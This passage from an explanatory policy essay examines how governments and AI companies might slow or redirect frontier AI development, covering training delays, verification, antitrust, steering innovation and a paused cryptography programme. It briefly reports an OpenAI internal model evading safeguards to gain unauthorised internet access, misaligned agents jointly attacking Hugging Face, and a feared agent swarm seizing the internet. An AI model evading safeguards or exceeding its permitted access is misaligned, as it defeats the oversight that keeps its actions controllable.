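The legitimacy of the decision is much more doubtful. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. In this case the government made no public finding, held no hearing beforehand and stated no test for restoring access. Just Security also notes that the president had issued a memorandum a week earlier insisting that no company should be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on. The government then made Anthropic cut off allies who were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their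 own critical systems. French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau concluded that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight".

The directive also controlled who could use two finished models but set no limit on training the next one. It therefore shows that Washington can stop a product quickly, which is easier than slowing a company's research.

### Amodei's three essays

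Dario Amodei's public position moved during 2026 from controlling releases to controlling research. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, with protections against political favouritism. The directive about Fable arrived two days after this proposal.

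By September Amodei thought this was not enough, because AI's growing role in building AI had sped up progress since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination between companies in democracies, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

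He also explained why he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023. Models were too weak then to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from the extra time. Models now misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Parekh summarises them: risk assessments before training and internal use as well as release; mandatory testing with power to block releases and internal training; embedded evaluators; a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps improve the next one; and capability thresholds that a developer may not pass without matching gains in safety.

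Anthropic has started with a two-week restriction after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will use the model for safety and security work but not to make later models more capable. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January, moved or begun moving well over 100 technical staff to safety and security, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company can drop them.

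The six-week delay sets a developer back the most. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks and about 8% in 14 days. The delays hold back at most this much growth, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

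Even if every day of waiting slowed progress by a full day, a company would have to train 26 successive frontier models with 14-day waits, or four with 90-day waits, to gain the year that Amodei wants. Anthropic's version is a useful trial of whether a company can follow such a rule, but it will hardly change the pace of development.

### Where the other companies stand

| Company | Stated position | Known action on pace |
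| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Limits on how far AI may exceed people, rising as safeguards improve | Delayed training its most powerful models in September |
| Google | Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's September essay | No announced delay |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, the chief executive, backed it too | No announced delay |
| Meta | No known support for a slowdown | No announced delay |

Parekh reports that Hassabis, Nadella, Altman and Elon Musk all agreed with Amodei's essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Earlier in the year, more than 1,100 AI workers had signed a letter asking the US government to help pace AI development, and The AI Daily Brief lists reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. But agreeing with an essay doesn't commit a company to slowing down, and only OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have announced delays. Mark Zuckerberg had opposed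 even the summer's plan for a regulator.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed its training after an internal model evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's third essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. The company considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI but wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures "and as human capabilities grow". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up.

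Both companies would hold back AI capabilities until safety catches up, but Amodei's waiting period is easier to enforce. An inspector can count 60 days, while there is no agreed scale for how much smarter than people a machine is. OpenAI's idea has the advantage of addressing where development ends up, since a waiting period only delays it.

Microsoft's position may be harder to keep consistent. It helped lead an open letter urging the government to protect open models, which OpenAI signed but Anthropic didn't. A company can sincerely want both slower frontier development and open models, but each open release gives rivals a newer model to build on and can't be withdrawn.

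David Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, objects to letting any of these people set the speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that the company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had expected similar accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. A common waiting period would tend to keep the companies in their current order, which is a good reason for a legislature to write the rule but a weaker one for having no rule.

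### The case against slowing down

If AI would save lives, delaying it means more people die. Amodei takes this seriously, partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a treatment would save 100,000 people a year, delaying it by six months means 50,000 more deaths. But slower progress at the frontier doesn't delay every cure by the same amount. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, so waiting six weeks for a better model would add less than 2% to that time. The delay would matter more if regulators sped up approval and research became the slowest step.

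A slowdown may also improve safety less than its supporters expect. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much this automation would speed up capabilities. If the speedup is small, ordinary regulation has more time to work.

Foreign competition is probably the most politically powerful objection to slowing AI development. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If they all delayed by six weeks, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and if they delayed by a year, they would lose all of it. He therefore wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while the two governments talk about safety. The restrictions might preserve the lead, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect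 that any proposal to slow down is meant to keep China behind.

President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports him saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", and ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) covers his claim that the risks were invented. The White House Accord two weeks later supported safety standards, but not a slower pace. Later in September, the administration set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

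In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. The outlook has changed a little since then. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

The Fable affair supports another objection, that governments will misuse a power to stop AI. An administration could hold back a model from a company that had criticised it and approve one from a friendlier rival. Short time limits, published reasons and court review would make this harder. The FRONTIER Act has most of these safeguards, and would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to avoid the safeguards by describing the problem as something else,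 such as an export issue.

### A game between two companies

Amodei and Altman can both want a slower pace and still race. In a simple model, two companies each decide whether to pace or race without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the first company's payoffs, and the second company faces the same ones.

| | The other paces | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first company paces | 4 | 0 |
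| The first company races | 3 | 3 |

If both companies pace their development, each gets a payoff of 4, because AI is safer and neither loses ground. A company that paces alone gets 0, and one that races gets 3 whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

If the other company paces with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so pacing is the better choice only if p exceeds 75%. If each company thinks the other is 70% likely to pace, both would race, although both would prefer that they both pace.

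Coordinating on pace is harder with more rivals. Suppose pacing is worth 4 to a company only if every rival also paces, and the company thinks each of its three rivals has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all three pace is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the company races.

Now suppose that racing against a company that paces is worth 5 instead of 3, because the racer captures the whole market. Racing is then better whatever the other company does. A company that races gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival paces, and 3 instead of 0 if its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer helps. Each company would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace, so both would end up with 3 instead of 4.

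People who disagree about a slowdown often disagree about the incentives that competitors face. If an uncontrolled AI would harm the winner as well, the situation is closer to one in which each side prefers to slow down as long as the others do, and reassurance could be enough. Trump's remark that the winner with AI wins describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do. Competition between frontier AI companies is probably also a prisoner's dilemma much of the time, since a few months' lead can bring in billions of dollars.

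Penalties can turn the second game back into the first. If a company that races against a pacer has a 50% chance of being caught and losing 4, its average payoff falls from 5 to 3. Early detection can also greatly reduce the trust the companies need to begin with. If a company that paces can spot a cheating rival and catch up, getting 2 instead of 0, its average payoff is 4p + 2(1 − p), where p is the chance that its rival paces. That exceeds the 3 it would get from racing whenever p is above 50%.

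### Checking that others have slowed down

Chips are a good starting point for verification because few companies can make the most advanced ones. A register could record who buys them and where they go. Data centres are hard to hide too, since the largest use as much electricity as a city and show up in satellite images. But neither the register nor satellite images can show whether a chip is training a model or answering customers' questions.

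The chips could supply some of that evidence. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that they occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its training runs. Governments would have to agree on how to protect the snapshots, because an inspector who could copy them could steal the weights.

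How a promise can be checked depends on what was promised. Chip records could help confirm that Anthropic started no large training run before January, but not that it kept to its 14-day wait, because the same model can do permitted security work and forbidden capability research on the same chips. Only someone inside the company, such as an embedded evaluator, could tell which work was being done.

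Verification doesn't have to be perfect if it is fast enough. *AI breakout time* borrows an idea from the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the breakout time is how long a cheat would need to pass the agreed limit. Suppose the limit forbids training runs of 10^27 operations, and each hidden chip works as fast as those Meta used for Llama 3.1, or about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day:

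- With 100,000 hidden chips, the forbidden run takes about 290 days.
- With a million, it takes about 29 days.

Inspections every three months would have a good chance of catching the first cheat in time, but the second could finish between visits. Newer chips and more efficient training would let both finish sooner. A cheat could also steal the weights of a finished model and skip most of the work, so an agreement on pace would depend on good security at every developer.

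### Antitrust law

American companies face a legal obstacle even if they trust each other. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to delay products looks a lot like a promise to limit supply. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

An agreement between AI companies to slow development may break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe. They have more room to agree on technical standards,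 such as how to test a monitoring system, particularly if anyone can adopt the standard and the agreement doesn't cover release dates.

The administration's endorsement of safety cooperation offers only limited protection against antitrust cases. State attorneys general can bring their own, and private parties can sue for three times their losses. A business might sue if it had paid more for an older model because its suppliers had agreed to delay a better one.

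Companies have safer options. Each can decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did in November, and they can lobby together for a law. Congress could also write an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision, and the government used it in the pandemic to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. A law that made every frontier developer wait 60 days would be simpler, because the companies wouldn't need to agree with each other.

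## Changing what gets built

If a law made every developer wait 60 days, they could still build the same systems afterward. Anyone who wants different systems has to influence which abilities companies develop, in what order and for whom.

### Differential technological development

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies should delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. This strategy, called differential technological development, is meant to shrink the gap between a danger and its remedy.

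Suppose that AI will be able to break into most hospital software in 12 months, and that other AI will be able to repair the flaws automatically in 18 months. Hospitals would be exposed for six months. If all AI research ran at half speed, those times would become 24 and 36 months, and hospitals would be exposed for a year. Developing the repair AI in 12 months instead of 18 would prevent the exposure without slowing any research.

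A slowdown helps more when the remedy depends on work that AI can't speed up much. Chan and colleagues think cyberattacks and defences could both move at the speed of AI, and so keep pace with each other. Vaccines could fall behind viruses. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. If a vaccine programme takes 18 months however fast AI research moves, and halving the speed of that research means the danger arrives in month 24 instead of month 12, the vaccine is ready six months early.

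In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed Bostrom's idea and described several ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. A safety technology makes the risky technology itself less dangerous, as a monitor does when it stops an agent leaving its test environment. A defensive technology limits the damage without changing the risky technology, as better security at Hugging Face would have done in July. A substitute offers similar benefits at lower risk. For example, a hospital could schedule its staff with a narrow program that can't write code or browse the web, rather than with a general agent.

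AI companies support the defensive part of this, at least in public. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the two companies and more than 100 others warned in an August letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The signatories asked everyone to strengthen their defences, though several of them were also building the models that made the warning necessary.

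### Telling protection from risk

A project described as safety research may not reduce the risks from AI. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to help make AI systems safer. The method later helped turn language models into ChatGPT, which set off much of the current race to develop AI.

It is more useful to ask what happens if attackers and defenders both get a technology, who gets it first, and how long the other side needs to respond. In August 2025 DARPA finished a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43 of them. Defenders can use such a system to repair flaws, but attackers can use it to find flaws to exploit. It protects people if the software's owners use it first and install the repairs, and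 endangers them otherwise.

Developers can therefore do some of the sorting by controlling access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Defenders might get a head start of about half a year, based on how far models with published weights lag in cybersecurity. That would not help a hospital much if it takes a year to update its systems.

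In code-breaking, protective research is hard to separate from dangerous research, even in principle. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers using a Claude model to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. This was clearly protective, because nobody had deployed HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day. The same skill is dangerous if it breaks encryption that banks already use. A manager can choose which systems to attack, but can't know beforehand which attacks will work or what else the method will break.

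People can rarely classify a whole technology as protective or risky, but they can more often classify a particular decision, such as which system to test, whom to tell or when to publish.

### Steering or redistribution?

Even a perfectly safe technology can leave many people worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask when a society should change the direction of innovation for the sake of workers. (Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, also has a post at Anthropic.)

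In the theory, a planner can influence which innovations people pursue, and cares about both the size of total income and how it is divided. Technology affects workers by changing the demand for their labour. The planner can also tax the winners and pay the losers, but safety nets are imperfect, so some of the money may be lost in the transfer.

A small example shows how the argument works. A society can have one of two innovations:

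| | Owners | Workers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation A | +12 | −4 | 8 |
| Innovation B | +4 | +3 | 7 |

In a market, the owners choose, and they pick A because they earn more from it. A planner who can move money freely also picks A, since a total of 8 can be divided to make everyone better off than a total of 7. But if the planner can't redistribute, and counts each unit for workers double because they are poorer, A is worth 12 − (2 × 4) = 4 and B is worth 4 + (2 × 3) = 10, so the planner picks B.

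Most real governments can redistribute, though at some cost. To make workers as well off under A as under B, the government must give them 7 units, turning a loss of 4 into a gain of 3. Owners can pay at most 8 before they would be better off under B. Redistribution therefore beats steering only if at least seven-eighths of what the owners pay reaches the workers. With a less efficient safety net, B is better. This matches the paper's result that steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient.

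Korinek and Stiglitz also say that an innovation is better for workers if it makes people more productive instead of replacing them, if the workers who gain are relatively poor, and if labour accounts for a large share of producing the goods involved. In a 2021 draft, they give the example of an intelligent assistant that makes workers more productive. An assistant for care workers would do well by these tests, because care workers are mostly badly paid and people do most of the work of care.

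They find that as AI improves and devalues labour, steering at first becomes more valuable. Past a critical threshold its value falls, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution, probably because wages make up less of people's income. If wages are 60% of a household's income, a 10% raise adds 6% to that income. If wages are only 5%, the same raise adds 0.5%, and the household would gain far more from a share of the owners' profits. They also find that any remaining steering should increasingly focus more on people's well-being and less on their productivity.

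Governments may have less freedom to choose between steering and redistribution than the theory suggests. Picking B leaves the owners 8 worse off than picking A, so they have as much reason to lobby against steering as against a large tax. A government too weak to tax them may therefore be unable to steer technology either. Steering does have one political advantage, because a new government can cancel a benefit in its first budget, while a technology that raises wages keeps raising them after the government changes.

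### Instruments

Governments can use at least eight kinds of instrument to change what gets built. They have recently used all of them on AI, though not always to steer it in a particular direction.

| Instrument | How it affects direction | Example and size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax | Changes the relative cost of machines and people | A US law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including AI chips, in the first year. |
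| Subsidy | Pays for research that companies neglect | Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on controlling AI. |
| Public compute | Lets outsiders pursue other ideas | Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in July 2025. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 AI chips. |
| Procurement | Creates a customer for particular uses | In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. |
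| Prize | Pays whoever solves a stated problem | DARPA gave $8.5 million to the top three teams in the final of its software-repair competition. |
| Advance market commitment | Promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, if it meets a standard | In November 2025 Britain promised up to £100 million for AI chips from British start-ups. |
| Liability | Makes a company pay for harm | Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. |
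| Ban | Removes a use from the market | Since February 2025 the EU has banned some uses, such as most emotion recognition at work. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. |

Taxes have the widest reach, and in the United States they probably push towards automation. A profitable company that buys $1 billion of chips can deduct the full cost in the first year, which cuts that year's tax bill by $210 million instead of spreading the saving over several years. Employers can also deduct wages immediately, but they pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages. For the firm from earlier that could replace a $50,000 worker with a $45,000 AI system, payroll tax adds $3,825 to the cost of the worker, so switching saves $8,825 instead of $5,000. A $9,000 tax on the AI system would stop the switch, but it would also stop switches that benefit society, such as one that frees the worker for a job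 that produces $60,000 of value.

Advance market commitments suit products that many people need but can't pay much for. Suppose an AI assistant for rural clinics would cost $50 million to develop, and the clinics could pay $20 million in total. No company would build it. If a government pledged another $40 million for an assistant that passed a clinical trial, a company would have a reason to try, and taxpayers would pay nothing if the assistant failed. The government would have to set the trial's standard carefully, because developers will build whatever meets it.

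Liability can cost developers a lot of money and still barely change the direction of AI development. The $1.5 billion settlement came to about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. But the judge had already ruled that training on books the company bought was lawful, so the case gave developers a reason to change how they acquire books but little reason to build different models.

Most public funding is small compared with the private money in AI. Isambard-AI cost about $300 million, around 4% of Anthropic's compute bill for 2025. The Alignment Project's initial fund was about $20 million, about as much as Anthropic earned every four hours in mid-2026. Sums like these can make a big difference to a neglected field with a few hundred researchers, but they won't draw a frontier developer away from coding agents.

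### Evidence from cars and energy

The best evidence that governments can redirect innovation comes from outside AI. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) studied patents by roughly 3,400 car-industry firms and inventors, separating "clean" patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles from "dirty" ones for combustion engines. Fuel taxes differ between countries, so a firm that depended on the German market faced different fuel prices from one that depended on the American market. The researchers worked out each firm's exposure from where it had patented in the past, then checked whether firms facing higher fuel prices changed what they invented.

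When fuel cost 10% more, firms filed about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones, so the ratio of clean to dirty patents rose by about 17%. Firms also tended to continue with whatever they had done before, so those with many combustion patents kept producing more. In the researchers' simulation, fuel prices had to rise by around 40% for the stock of clean inventions to overtake the dirty stock within 15 years.

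Grants can work too. Sabrina Howell (2017) compared small energy companies that narrowly won a grant from the US Department of Energy with companies that narrowly missed one. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Larger, later grants had much less effect. This is encouraging for small programmes like the Alignment Project, at least where a researcher mainly needs enough money to show that an idea works.

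Price signals are harder to use for AI than for cars. A litre of petrol releases a known amount of carbon, so a government can tax the harm through the fuel. Nobody can measure the harm from AI this way. A tax on compute would raise the cost of a medical model and a hacking agent alike, and might favour whichever earned more. A car company can also move engineers from engines to batteries, but an AI company often can't separate its work like this because helpful and harmful abilities come from the same training run.

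AI companies could respond to incentives slowly or quickly. David Popp's 2002 study of American energy patents found that inventors took up to five years to make a little over half of their eventual response to higher energy prices. Five years is a very long time in AI. But AI companies copied the success of coding agents within months, so they may respond much faster than carmakers if someone offers enough money.

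The dependence on past work applies best to AI, since AI developers also build on what they already have. So a push towards a neglected kind of AI will take less effort the earlier it comes.

### Do governments know enough to choose?

Many economists think governments should fund basic research and let markets choose the direction, because officials don't know which technologies will work. In 1982, for example, the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build intelligent computers from specialised parallel hardware and programs based on formal logic. The project cost over 50 billion yen, but ordinary computers soon outperformed its machines, and AI's later success came mostly from neural networks.

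Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) takes a position between the two camps. It accepts that competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment with new methods, but argues that the direction of technology can still be systematically distorted, as when a company doesn't pay for the harm it causes. Correcting a distortion takes less knowledge than choosing an invention. For example, governments that taxed fuel didn't have to know whether hybrid or battery-powered cars would succeed.

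They did have to know that burning fuel was harmful, and roughly how harmful. For AI, this knowledge is often missing, for the reasons Collingridge gave. An official can't set the right tax on AI tutors without knowing whether the tutors make pupils less curious.

Prizes and purchase commitments reduce the problem, because a government only has to describe the result it wants and pays only if someone achieves it. Governments can also favour projects that are useful under many forecasts. For example, repairing hospital software protects patients from human hackers even if AI progress stops. The objection is therefore strong against spending heavily on one technical approach, as Japan did, but weak against paying for defences.

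The tax code and military contracts already favour some kinds of AI, so a government influences what gets built even if it adopts no new policy. A government that thinks it knows too little to steer AI development could at least check which kinds its existing policies favour.

### The pause in cryptography research

In cryptography, a government agency may know as much as the companies do. The US National Security Agency breaks codes and protects American ones. In late 2026 it reportedly persuaded three frontier developers to stop developing one ability.

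*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks, under way since the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

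News of the request broke in early December, but the pause began earlier. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, and that Google's work had almost stopped in November. One of them said Anthropic had been holding back since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work, limiting what customers could do with commercial models, and getting a "first look" at any significant finding.

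On December 2, the government made part of this public. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), officials said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should resist quantum computers.

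In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also moved up the date for switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

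The government tried to delay the attack and bring forward the defence, which is close to what Bostrom recommended. This is difficult because research on attacks is also part of the defence.

### Goldwasser's argument against slowing

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, made this point on December 4. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and supports caution about when to disclose a discovery. But she opposes slowing discovery itself. People can trust a cryptographic system only because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. And mathematics doesn't stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause wouldn't stop an adversary from finding the same weakness. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which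 the article discloses.)

The joint statement cites her argument and contains some of the best evidence for it. If two companies separately found such weaknesses within months, a third could too. Others expect AI to help defenders on balance. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who said in July that the timing could hardly be better because the world is already replacing its old methods and needs to know which new ones to trust.

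A short delay can still be useful. Defenders already know enough to start work, but many will need months or years to finish, and a working attack would be worth stealing during that time. A pause on turning known weaknesses into practical attacks therefore seems defensible. A halt to nearly all AI cryptography research is much harder to justify, because it also stops the search for unreported weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources described the leading American companies as being at a virtual standstill, which sounds like the broader halt.

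### Which conditions did the pause meet?

The government could see where development was heading because the companies told it, but hardly anyone else could. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that neither the companies nor NIST, the agency responsible for civilian standards, would say which methods were weak, and that the experts who knew had apparently agreed to keep quiet. Some secrecy was necessary, since naming the weakness too early could help attackers. But the public could have known about the pause in October without learning any of the mathematics.

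Nearly everyone values safe bank accounts and private messages, but the NSA may have been weighing other interests too. A "first look" would also let the agency use a weakness for spying before anyone repaired it. No legislature or public body seems to have debated how to balance spying and security, and Soghoian distrusts the government's existing process for doing so.

The case is weakest on authority. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. On December 8 the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). A company that wanted to challenge the request would have had no order to take to court. Sam Altman nevertheless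 thinks the government is right to make such decisions about encryption, which he called a special case. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, but approves of it as smart and proactive. It may well have been smart, but voters can't hold anyone responsible for a decision that officials won't confirm.

The pause took effect quickly and without a new law. Whether the harm is bearable depends on how long the pause lasts. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. On that estimate, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. On Amodei's estimate of a 6-to-12-month lead, it has used between a sixth and a third. Clearances would add to the harm, since many of the companies' experts are foreign and some could lose access to their own work. *AI encryption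 research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large technology companies and independent experts think the controls would harm national security.

The pause also binds only companies that agreed to it. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign developers would do the research Americans could not. They probably will in time, so the delay is useful mainly if banks, hospitals and governments replace their encryption before it ends. Congress could make a future pause easier to defend by requiring a written order with an expiry date, a confidential report to the intelligence committees, and a public notice that names the field of research but not the weakness.
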